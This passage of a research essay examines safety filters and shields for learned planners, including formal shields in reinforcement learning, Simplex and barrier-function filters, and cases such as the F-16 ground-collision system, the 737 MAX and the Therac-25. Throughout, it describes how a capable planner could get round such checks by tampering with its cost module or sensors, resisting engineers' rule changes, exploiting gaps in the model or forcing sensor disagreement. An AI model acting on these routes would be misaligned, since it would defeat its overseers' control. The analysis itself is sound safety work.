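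Another approach is to have the planner treat the user's instructions as evidence about what the user wants. The planner then visits the user as soon as possible to find out more. But it may ignore a genuine correction if it misjudges the evidence, and it might even interrogate the user by force.

These results assume that the reward function affects nothing else in the world. If other agents could read the reward function, the planner might alter it to appear more cooperative. The analysis also assumes that training has produced a planner that pursues the intended objective, the assumption Turner questions.

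LeCun's design combines both ways of judging. The intrinsic cost module scores imagined states by its present rules, which gives the planner no reason to change those rules and may give it a reason to resist engineers who want to change them. But the critic learns from memory to predict later intrinsic costs. If the robot altered the intrinsic cost module and then recorded less discomfort, the critic could learn to predict lower costs from altering it again.

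Making the module unchangeable would prevent this, but the planner could still give it misleading inputs, as in the example of the edited films. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate form of tampering. One defence is to score the predicted state of the world instead of the camera image, since a good world model would represent the film as a film. A commenter on Byrnes's reply points out that LeCun's intrinsic cost does take predicted states as its input. Byrnes answers that people might not understand the learned representation well enough to label its states as good or bad. The representation would also change as the world model learned, while the module reading it stayed the same.

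## What does a shield guarantee about the policy it filters?

A *shield* is a safety filter that engineers compute from a formal rule and a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to reinforcement learning from earlier work on other computer systems. Under certain conditions, the paper's shield enforces the rule on any policy, however capable.

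### Computing the safe set

Engineers first write a rule that marks some states as unsafe. They then model the environment as an opponent in a game. The planner picks an action, and the opponent can pick any outcome the model allows, however unlikely.

An algorithm starts with all the states that satisfy the rule. It deletes every state from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. Each deletion can leave another state without such an action, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining states form the *safe set*, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in this set. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before it reaches the edge; the repeated deletions determine how early it has to start.

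Suppose the water in a tank must stay at levels 1 to 5. At each step, users draw 0 or 1 units, and an open valve adds 2.

| Level | Next level if the valve is closed | Next level if the valve is open | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | Open |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | Either |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 | Either |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | Closed |
| 5 | 4 or 5 | 6 or 7 | Closed |

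Every level has at least one action that keeps the tank within its limits, so the algorithm deletes nothing. The policy must open the valve at level 1 and close it at levels 4 and 5, and it can do either at levels 2 and 3.

If the rule allowed only levels 1 and 2, no shield would exist. At level 1, closing the valve might empty the tank and opening it might raise the level to 3, so the algorithm deletes level 1. At level 2, the only action that obeys the rule is closing the valve, which leads to level 1 or 2. Because level 1 has been deleted, that action is no longer safe, so the algorithm deletes level 2 as well and the safe set is empty.

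Alshiekh and colleagues use a larger, 100-litre tank. To limit wear on the valve, their rule also requires each setting to last at least three seconds. The shield therefore has to track recent switches as well as the water level, which gives a game with 602 states. It forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second could fill the tank. Their program computed this shield in less than a second.

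### Why the policy doesn't matter

We can prove by induction that a system that starts in the safe set stays there. Suppose it is in the safe set after t steps. The algorithm kept its current state in the set because at least one action from that state leads only to states in the set, so the shield has an action to allow. The shield allows only such actions, so the system is also in the safe set after t + 1 steps. Every state in the safe set satisfies the rule, so the rule always holds.

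This proof uses no facts about the policy, so the policy could be random, highly capable or trained to empty the tank. The proof holds even if the opponent helps the policy. For example, if the planner controlled the demand for water by setting its price, it still couldn't empty the tank as long as demand stayed at 0 or 1.

The shield also blocks no more than it has to. If the algorithm deleted a state in round n, then whatever the policy does from that state, some series of possible outcomes can lead to a violation of the rule within n steps. A shield that let the system enter such a state could no longer guarantee that the rule would hold.

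A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions or correct the action it chooses. At level 1, the list would contain only "open". A correcting shield would let the policy choose "close" and then open the valve anyway. Both methods give the same guarantee. A list requires a policy that can accept one, whereas correction also works on a finished policy that has no information about the shield. If several safe actions are available, the correcting shield can substitute a fixed one or the one the policy ranks highest, and which it uses can affect what the policy learns.

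### When the model is wrong

Suppose the users of the small tank sometimes draw 2 units, which the engineers thought impossible. The shield still allows the policy to close the valve at level 2, and a demand of 2 then empties the tank. No other action the shield allows would let such a demand empty the tank.

How often the tank runs dry now depends on the policy. Suppose demand is 2 in one step out of 1,000, and otherwise 0 or 1 with equal probability. A policy that tosses a coin whenever the shield allows both actions has the valve closed at level 2 in about one step out of 16, so it empties the tank about once in 16,000 steps. A policy rewarded for low levels, perhaps because heating less water saves energy, closes the valve whenever the shield allows it. It spends about half its steps at level 2 with the valve closed, so it empties the tank about once in 2,000 steps.

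The second policy needs no information about the larger demand, because its reward favours the one state where the model is wrong. Testing the shield with the coin-tossing policy for 2,000 steps would have about an 88% chance of finding no problem. A planner that could predict a large demand and aimed to empty the tank would only have to reach level 2 in time.

The engineers can correct this error by adding a demand of 2 to the model and running the algorithm again. The new shield differs only in requiring an open valve at level 2. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that a shield whose only task is to keep a system out of bad states remains valid if its model includes events that can't happen, but may fail if the model omits events that can.

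A model that includes every event engineers can imagine can leave them with no shield. For example, if the model allows demand as high as 3, which is more than the valve can supply, the algorithm deletes every level.

Alshiekh and colleagues' proof doesn't apply once the environment departs from the model. Their algorithm counts the game as won when this happens, so the shield may then allow any action. Engineers can add a fallback such as braking or landing, but they need a separate argument that it will work.

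### Four conditions

The proof assumes that every outcome is in the model, that the safe set excludes all the harmful states, and that the shield checks every action using the true state. These assumptions give four conditions for the guarantee:

1. **The model covers everything that can happen.** The unexpected demand of 2 violated this condition.
2. **The rule covers the harm.** A policy can keep the small tank within its limits while wearing out the valve by switching it at every step. Alshiekh and colleagues needed their three-second rule to prevent this.
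3. **Every action passes through the shield.** The shield controls only the inlet valve, so it can't stop a policy that also has access to a drain or can persuade a caretaker to empty the tank.
4. **The planner cannot alter the shield or its sensors.** If the planner jams the gauge at 3, the shield will let it open or close the valve at every level.

The planner's capability matters only because it can affect whether these conditions hold. While they hold, any planner has to open the valve at level 1, however capable it is. But a more capable planner is more likely to find an event missing from the model, a harm the rule doesn't cover, an action the shield doesn't check or a way to change a sensor reading. Engineers could include tampering in the model and have the shield block it, but they would have to list the ways to tamper, and the planner might discover others.

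Sensors can also fail without tampering. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep a vehicle out of any state marked as a collision but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Experiments in simulators can hide this problem. When Alshiekh and colleagues shielded a program playing the submarine game Seaquest, the program received only screen images, while the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A shield on a real submarine would depend on instruments, and one on a car might depend on a neural network, which would make a learned component part of the safety system.

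### Allowing some risk

The algorithm treats a one-in-a-million outcome in the same way as a likely one. If every action carries a small risk, because brakes sometimes fail for example, no absolute shield exists. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use probabilities. For each action, they calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, assuming that the planner behaves as safely as possible afterwards. An action a is allowed if

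δ × risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. At δ = 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

They tested this on PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. The shield looked ten steps ahead, using a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned from smaller mazes. The table shows the share of wins over 300 training games.

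| Maze size | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield improved the average score in every maze, including the largest. But three or four ghosts could gradually surround the player, and a shield that looked only ten steps ahead couldn't prevent this for long enough for the player to win many games.

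Small risks can also add up, and looking further ahead would not fix this. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a system that passes through three stages. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% risk of failure. At each of the first two, the policy can choose a safe action or one with an extra 10% risk. If the policy acts safely afterwards, the risky action at either stage has a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. This is less than twice the minimum of 10%, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it both times. A policy that takes both risks fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

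The shield evaluates each action as if the policy will be careful afterward, but nothing forces it to be. A policy that gains from each risk will keep taking risks. If an action has a 1% chance of failure and the policy takes it 100 times, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

### A budget for risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by keeping a running budget. The system starts with a budget p, the highest acceptable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. When the policy chooses an action, it also assigns a budget q(s′) to each possible next state s′. The shield requires the average of these budgets to be no more than the current budget q(s):

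Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q(s)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Each new budget must also be at least the lowest risk achievable from s′, so an unsafe state must have a budget of 1.

The average budget never exceeds p. Every failed run has a budget of 1 and no budget is negative, so the share of runs that fail can't exceed p. Like the proof for absolute shields, this proof holds however the policy chooses among its available options.

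With a budget of 20% in the three-stage example, the policy can take the first risky action. Its 10% chance of failure uses half the budget, which leaves at most (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 11.1%, for the second stage. The second risky action needs 19%, so the policy can't choose it with certainty, but it can choose it at random about 12% of the time, which brings the overall risk to 20%.

The team tested the method in several small simulated environments, limiting the probability of failure to between 0.1% and 5%. The largest environment was a version of PAC-MAN with one ghost, more than 100,000 safety-relevant states and a limit of 1%. The shielded planner stayed within the limit in every environment, during and after training. But the method needs the true probability of every event that affects safety, and in these tests the simulators supplied those probabilities.

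Heck and colleagues prove that a shield can't do as well if it observes only the policy's actions so far. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that always leads to failure, and the acceptable risk is 50%. A policy that takes the bad exit in either room but not the other is acceptable, while one that takes it in both always fails. In any single run, the shield observes only one room and has no information about what the policy would have done in the other, so it must either block some acceptable policies or let an unacceptable one through. This problem doesn't arise for an absolute shield. The budget method avoids it because the policy has to divide its budget between the rooms before the coin lands.

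The same example shows why it matters that a shield stays fixed during a run. Suppose a shield starts by allowing only safe exits but can add permissions during the run. If the robot is in the left room, the shield could permit the bad exit, because a shield with only that extra permission would meet the 50% limit. If the robot is in the right room on another run, the shield could permit the bad exit there for the same reason. Each resulting shield is safe when used from the start, but the robot now fails every time. Heck and colleagues show that updating the shield between runs avoids the problem.

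A planner's knowledge can also undermine a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose a shield allows a robot to cross a bridge because gusts cause only 1% of crossings to fail. If the planner can predict gusts from a cue missing from the shield's model, and it gains from failure, it could cross only during gusts and fail every time. An absolute shield doesn't have this weakness because it allows a crossing only if the robot would be safe in the worst gust its model includes.

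### Learning the probabilities

Engineers seldom know the exact probabilities, but they can estimate them from data. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a range for each probability and build a shield that works for the worst values in those ranges. The limit on risk holds if the ranges contain all the true values, which they do with at least 95% confidence.

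The experiments compared the robust shield with one that treated the estimates as exact, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. That shield often broke the limit with small or moderate numbers of samples. The robust shield kept to the limit, but at first it was so cautious that the planner earned less reward. With very few samples in one version of PAC-MAN, the ranges were too wide for any shield to exist. Each safety figure came from only 15 test games in each of three training runs, so the proof is better evidence for the method than these results are.

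Data alone can't show that an event is impossible. If nobody has drawn 2 units from the tank in 1,000 steps, the probability of such a demand could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. The robust method therefore requires either a list of all possible events or a minimum probability for any possible event. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that improves its estimates while the planner learns, but it also needs a list of possible events at the start.

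*ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of risk instead of a model, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. Doing without a model makes the shield easier to apply, but its test for safety is no longer a fixed rule that people can check beforehand.

### When the shield can't see everything

A shield may be unable to determine exactly which state the system is in. Carr and colleagues' shield therefore tracks every state consistent with the actions and observations so far, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of those states.

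Suppose the small tank's gauge shows only "low" for levels 1 and 2 and "high" for levels 3 to 5. When the gauge first reads low, the shield must open the valve because the level might be 1. If the gauge still reads low at the next step, the level must be 2, since opening the valve leads from level 1 to 2 or 3 and from level 2 to 3 or 4. The policy can then open or close the valve. If the gauge gave the same first reading for levels 1 and 4, neither action would be safe and there would be no shield.

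Carr and colleagues tested such shields in six small grid worlds, with tasks such as avoiding moving robots and reaching a goal before running out of fuel. In 5,000 training episodes, an unshielded planner broke the safety rule in 3,153 on average, while a shielded one never did. When they removed the shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the planner broke the rule in 1,867 episodes, so the policy was not safe without the shield.

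The computation becomes much harder because the shield has to consider sets of states. Five water levels can form 31 sets, and 20 levels can form more than a million. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that computation time can grow exponentially in the worst case and proposes dividing a large problem into smaller parts.

### How large a system can a shield cover?

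When the shield can see the full state, the time needed to find an absolute safe set grows in proportion to the size of the model. But models quickly become very large. Ten vehicles with 100 possible positions each have 10²⁰ joint positions. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods can handle environments with billions of states (a billion is 10⁹), but real applications may need far more.

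Leaving out irrelevant details can greatly reduce the number of states to analyze. In one PAC-MAN maze, Jansen and colleagues reduced about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹² by ignoring which dots the player had collected. They also treated each ghost separately and considered only positions within ten steps. The computation for the largest maze still took nearly six hours on a single processor.

People also have to decide what is safe to leave out of the model. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) consider writing the model the main remaining obstacle for users of their shielding software, though they have automated this step for a family of grid worlds. The software also stores every state individually, which limits it to small problems. Aircraft and robots need other methods because their positions and speeds vary continuously.

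## How do safety filters work in aircraft, vehicles and other machines?

A moving car can be at any distance from a wall and at any speed, so engineers can't list all its states and delete the unsafe ones. They can often describe the safe states with a formula instead, or have a computer simulate what would happen if the car braked now. *Runtime assurance* means running an unverified controller under a verified safety filter. The controller may be a neural network, a program too complex to verify, or a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes filters that switch to a backup controller at the last safe moment and filters that change the planner's action only as much as safety requires.

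### Switching at the last safe moment

The *Simplex* architecture, which Sha helped develop in the 1990s, combines a planner with a monitor and a simple backup controller. The planner normally controls the machine. The monitor switches to the backup controller when waiting any longer would make a safety violation unavoidable.

Consider a car that is d metres from a wall and approaching it at speed v. If the brakes can slow it by at most b, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. Its safety margin is

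h = d − v²/(2b)

and the car is safe while h ≥ 0. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with b = 8 m/s² and the wall 40 metres away, it needs 25 metres to stop, so h is 15 metres.

Suppose the planner holds this speed and the monitor checks the car every tenth of a second. At each check, the monitor calculates where the car would be at the next one if the planner kept control. After 0.7 seconds the wall is 26 metres away. By the next check the car would be 24 metres from the wall, too close to stop in time, so the backup controller brakes fully now and the car stops a metre from the wall.

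Engineers may have no formula for an aircraft's safe set. The monitor can instead simulate the backup controller's manoeuvre from the present state. That state is safe if the simulated machine stays within its limits and reaches a condition it can remain in, such as standing still for a car or circling at a safe height for a plane. The method suits complicated machines and changing surroundings, but the simulation becomes more sensitive to errors the further ahead it runs.

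Switching between the planner and the backup controller can be rough. A car that intervened only by braking as hard as possible would be uncomfortable for passengers, and a filter that switches rapidly back and forth at the edge of the safe set can wear out machinery. Some filters therefore leave the backup controller in charge until the machine is clearly out of danger.

### Changing the action as little as possible

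A *control barrier function* is a margin like h that a filter uses to limit how fast a machine may approach danger. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −kh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and k is a constant that engineers choose. With k = 1 per second, a car with a margin of 15 metres may lose it at no more than 15 metres per second. The permitted rate falls as the margin shrinks, and when the margin is zero it may not shrink at all.

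The distance to the wall shrinks at rate v, and an acceleration a changes the stopping distance at rate va/b. The margin therefore changes at

dh/dt = −v − va/b

With v = 20 and b = 8, this is −20 − 2.5a. At 40 metres from the wall it must be at least −15, so a can be at most −2 m/s². The filter doesn't change a command to brake harder than that, but it replaces a command to hold speed with braking at 2 m/s², the smallest change that meets the condition. The table gives the limit at other distances for the same speed.

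| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | What a switching filter would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | 6 m/s² | Nothing |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | Nothing |
| 40 m | 15 m | −2 m/s² | Nothing |
| 30 m | 5 m | −6 m/s² | Nothing |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² | Brake fully |

If the planner keeps trying to hold the car's speed from 40 metres, the filter's braking builds up to about 6.6 m/s² and then eases as the car creeps towards the wall. The filter intervenes earlier than a switching filter but never has to brake fully. A larger k delays the intervention. With k = 2, the filter would let the car accelerate at up to 4 m/s² from the same position, but would have to brake harder later.

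When a machine has more than one control, as most do, the filter searches for the combination of control settings closest to the planner's choice that meets the barrier condition. It usually does this by minimising the sum of the squared differences. For many machines the condition is linear in the controls, so a computer can solve the problem many times a second.

The method works only if some available action always meets the condition. Full braking gives dh/dt = 0, so the car has such an action whenever h is zero or more. If the engineers had used distance alone as the margin, its rate of change would have been −v whatever the brakes did at that moment, so the filter could not have enforced the condition. Hobbs and colleagues consider finding a large safe set the main challenge. For complex machines, the safe sets that engineers can calculate are often much smaller than the true one, so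 the filter restricts the planner more than necessary.

The Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, lets people anywhere submit programs that drive a group of small robots around an arena of about 12 by 14 feet. Checking each program beforehand would take the staff too long, so the laboratory runs the code without examining it and uses a barrier filter to adjust any movement that would cause a collision. The robots are slow and the arena is small and well measured, which makes the safe set unusually easy to find.

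### The same car on a wet road

Suppose rain has cut the car's real braking limit from 8 to 4 m/s², but the filter still uses 8. Stopping from 20 m/s now takes 50 metres, so a car 40 metres from the wall will hit it whatever the driver's skill. Braking fully from there would reduce the speed at impact to about 9 m/s. The switching filter calculates a margin of 15 metres, so it does not brake until the wall is 26 metres away, and the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s.

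Engineers could set b to 4 permanently. The filter would then be safe on wet roads, but at 40 metres from a wall it would limit the car to about 18 m/s even on a dry road, where 25 m/s would be safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe a more general version, in which the barrier condition has to hold for every disturbance within a stated range. The engineers still have to choose the range, and icy roads could fall outside it.

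A good driver would have noticed the rain and slowed down much earlier. The planner had the information that would have kept the car safe, but the filter could not use it. A careful planner therefore still improves safety.

### Is a filter easier to verify than a planner?

According to Hobbs and colleagues, verifying a filter does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change that controller. The braking filter's proof uses only the car's distance, speed and brakes, so, like a shield's proof, it doesn't depend on any facts about the planner.

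Hobbs and colleagues caution that the guarantee, like a shield's, fails if the real machine differs significantly from the model. A filter can also make a system more expensive, add parts that can fail and give attackers more openings. They advise against using one where a simple controller would do the job or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. They intend filters to increase confidence in a system, but engineers still need some confidence in the planner itself.

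The filter itself also has to be checked, and a second filter added to check it would need checking too. Supporters of Simplex address this by making the switching rule and the backup controller simple enough to verify completely, while others rely on mathematical proofs for more complex filters.

Filters also tend to grow as engineers add hazards for them to handle. A drone may need one filter to keep it off the ground and another to keep it out of forbidden airspace. Separate filters are easier to verify, but something has to choose between them when both are about to act. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the drone may enter forbidden airspace to avoid hitting the ground. A single filter covering both hazards could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost much more and take much longer to develop.

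How hard a safety filter is to verify depends on the number of hazards and how they interact. Adding neurons to the planner does not change the number of hazards, but giving it new abilities might. If a delivery drone learns to open doors, for example, its filter needs new rules.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged plane into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16s in 2014, is a Simplex filter in which the pilot is the planner. It predicts the path the plane would follow if a recovery began now and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment, it levels the wings and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

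In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 while an instructor in another plane shouted "recover" over the radio. During the instructor's third call, the F-16's collision avoidance system took control and recovered the plane less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* explains that the recovery was higher than usual because the system assumed that the engine would stay at full afterburner and the pilot would stay unconscious. The student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder.

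An unconscious pilot isn't planning anything, so this rescue is weak evidence that a filter can overrule a capable planner. Cases of spatial disorientation are better evidence. A pilot in cloud may feel that the plane is level when it is diving upside down. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that disorientation was the most common cause of the dangerous positions that triggered a recovery. Such a pilot may be alert and have far more information than the system about the mission, the weather and the other planes, but the system has a more reliable estimate of where the ground is.

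The most recent Air Force count that The Aviationist cites is from 2022, when the service credited the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Cremedas (2022), in *Software Saves Lives*, gives 11 F-16s, three F-22s and 15 people, but adds that Lockheed Martin, one of the developers, considered only one of the F-22 cases definite. Counting a save requires judging whether the pilot would have recovered unaided. The counts also exclude crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Still, the Air Force was expanding and upgrading the F-16 system in 2026, according to captions in its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), and the US Navy plans to install a version on its F/A-18s.

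### How the system avoids unnecessary recoveries

Pilots were reluctant at first to let a computer fly their planes. One told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering.

In 1995, researchers studied when an automatic recovery would interfere with pilots by having them fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. The pilots started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, then rated its timing and their anxiety. For each recovery, the researchers measured how much longer the pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left, because an alert pilot would already have pulled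 up.

The filter rarely has to intervene because pilots are afraid of the ground and normally act before it does. An artificial planner that gained from flying low and had learned no other goal might fly at the edge of the safe set all the time, and the same filter would then intervene constantly.

Engineers also listed situations in which the system must not act, such as landing, refuelling in the air and flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. It does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could cause the system to roll the plane upside down and pull towards the ground. The pilot can choose a setting with smaller safety buffers for low flying, interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch made pilots trust the system more.

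A shield's guarantee has four conditions, one of which is that the planner cannot alter the shield. An off switch breaks that condition. This does little harm in an F-16 because the pilot also wants to avoid hitting the ground and turns the system off only for other reasons. The F-16's record is therefore good evidence that a simple filter can correct a capable planner's mistakes, but almost no evidence that it can stop a planner that wants to do what the filter forbids.

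### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a simple automatic system with fewer precautions, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down when the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s. The plane had a sensor for this angle on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly brought it back up, but the plane crashed into the Java Sea soon after he handed control to the first officer, killing all 189 people on board. Another sensor failure led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX on 10 March 2019, which killed 157.

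Both crews had other instruments, including the second sensor's readings, but MCAS did not use them. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash. The day before that crash, a different Lion Air crew encountered the same fault on the same plane. They cut the power to the motor that MCAS used to push the nose down, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but at high speed they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

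Boeing changed MCAS before US regulators allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep, and it can't push the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

These changes favour the pilots when there is doubt, as the F-16 system does when a sensor fails. Deferring to the planner makes sense if it is more trustworthy than a filter with bad data. With an untrusted planner it would be a weakness, because the planner could escape the filter by making two sensors disagree. Engineers would then need a backup action that is safe without the failed sensor, and an aircraft in flight may not have one.

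### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine without the independent hardware interlocks of an earlier model, relying on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published a detailed investigation in 1993.

The machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a beam about a hundred times as strong at a metal target, which had to be in place between the beam and the patient. In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. If the operator finished the correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the software did not register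 the change. The machine then fired the strong beam without the target in place. In the first accident, the patient was due to receive 180 rads and probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second.

The older Therac-20 had the same software error, but its hardware interlocks prevented the overdose, so at worst the machine blew a fuse. The interlocks were much simpler than the software and had no information about the treatment plan, but they could stop the beam if the equipment was in the wrong position. They also hid the software error, so the older machine's good record gave the maker false confidence in the code.

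The Therac-25 had software checks, but one of them failed in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program checked the position of the equipment only if a certain variable was not zero. It added 1 to this variable on each pass through a loop, but the variable could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If an operator pressed a button at that moment, the program skipped the check. The check was part of the same complex program whose errors it was supposed to catch, which Sha's rule of separation excludes. The maker later added independent hardware protection.

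### Backup controllers that nobody has verified

A traditional Simplex filter needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe. Proving this is practical for a braking car but very hard for, say, 15 aircraft whose paths all cross. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking each backup plan just before it might be needed.

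The filter always stores one plan that it has already found to be safe indefinitely, such as braking to a stop and staying there. At every step, the planner proposes an action, and the backup controller proposes a complete plan that starts with that action. The filter simulates the new plan and stores it in place of the old one if it is safe. Otherwise, it keeps the old plan. The machine then carries out the first action of the stored plan, and the filter keeps the rest for the next step.

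The car is again 28 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road. The planner proposes holding its speed for another tenth of a second, and the backup controller adds full braking after that. The filter accepts this plan because it needs 27 metres, 2 at constant speed and 25 to brake. At 26 metres, the planner makes the same proposal, and the filter rejects the new plan because it again needs 27. The car then carries out the rest of the old plan, which is full braking. It would do the same if the backup controller's software had crashed, or if the controller had proposed accelerating into the wall.

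Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the planner and the backup controller propose. The proof is by induction. The machine starts with a safe plan, what remains of a safe plan after its first action is still safe, and the filter replaces a plan only with another safe one. A filter that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem, so they prove a second one about usefulness. It shows that the planner never loses control if each of its actions leaves some safe plan available, the backup controller always finds such a plan, and the filter always recognises it as safe.

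In a simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle. Two of the planes collided when the networks controlled them directly. With the safety filter, the planes kept 1,500 feet apart and crossed in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

A learned controller can thus handle the difficult task of finding an escape while a simpler mechanism checks it, much like Sha's verified check on an unverified sorting program. But checking a plan for 15 aircraft requires much more than checking that a list is in order. The filter needs an accurate model of the machine, and if the effects of an action are uncertain, it has to calculate all the states that could follow. If it runs out of time, it uses the stored plan, so slow checking reduces performance but not safety.

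### Learned filters for harms without equations

For all these filters, someone has to write the harm as a formula. Engineers can do this for hitting a wall, but they can hardly do it for spilling a bag of sweets. In 2025, Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy proposed *latent safety filters*, which learn to recognise such harms from camera images.

The filter uses a world model that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how the robot's actions will change it. A classifier learns from labelled examples which latent states are failures. The filter then uses reinforcement learning to estimate which states still allow failure to be avoided, the equivalent of h ≥ 0 for the car. This also produces a policy trained only to avoid failure. If the planner's next action would lead to a state with too small a margin, the filter substitutes that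 policy's action. In hardware tests, such filters helped keep a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag, including when a person controlled the arm remotely.

The filter covers harms that a formula can't, but it is no longer simple, because its state, predictions and criterion for failure are all learned. Engineers can freeze the networks before use, so the filter may still be fixed, but they can't give a proof like the one for the braking car unless they can bound the networks' errors. Byrnes objects that a planner's search may find the errors of a frozen network in LeCun's cost module, and the same objection applies here.

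In later work in 2025, Junwon Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy noted that a latent filter can confidently classify a dangerous situation as safe if the situation is unlike anything in the training data. Their version estimates how uncertain the world model is and treats very uncertain predictions as hazards. This makes the robot avoid unfamiliar situations, including harmless ones. The method also depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong.

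Matthew Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy studied overheating, a harm that an ordinary camera may not show. They found that a filter trained only on colour images, which were an imperfect proxy for temperature, could learn to avoid images of the failure instead of preventing it. Adding other sensor readings during training helped a robot arm keep a pot of wax from overheating, and the robot then needed only the ordinary camera in use. However, the engineers had to know beforehand that they needed to measure temperature.

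## Which rules can a fixed monitor enforce?

A braking filter uses a model of the car to predict what will happen next. Software monitors often have no model of the program they check. Such a monitor keeps a record of the program's steps, receives each new step just before it happens, and can respond only by stopping the program. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules this kind of monitor can enforce. His theorem makes no assumptions about the program, so it applies to a learned planner of any ability.

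### Schneider's theorem

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, which take one bit of memory, however long or complicated the program is. It starts in "no file read" and allows every step. Once the program reads a file, the monitor moves to "file read" and stays there. It still allows other steps, but if the program tries to send a message, the monitor stops it before the message goes out.

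Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a *safety property*. This means that an observer can recognise every violation after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. The argument follows from what the monitor lacks:

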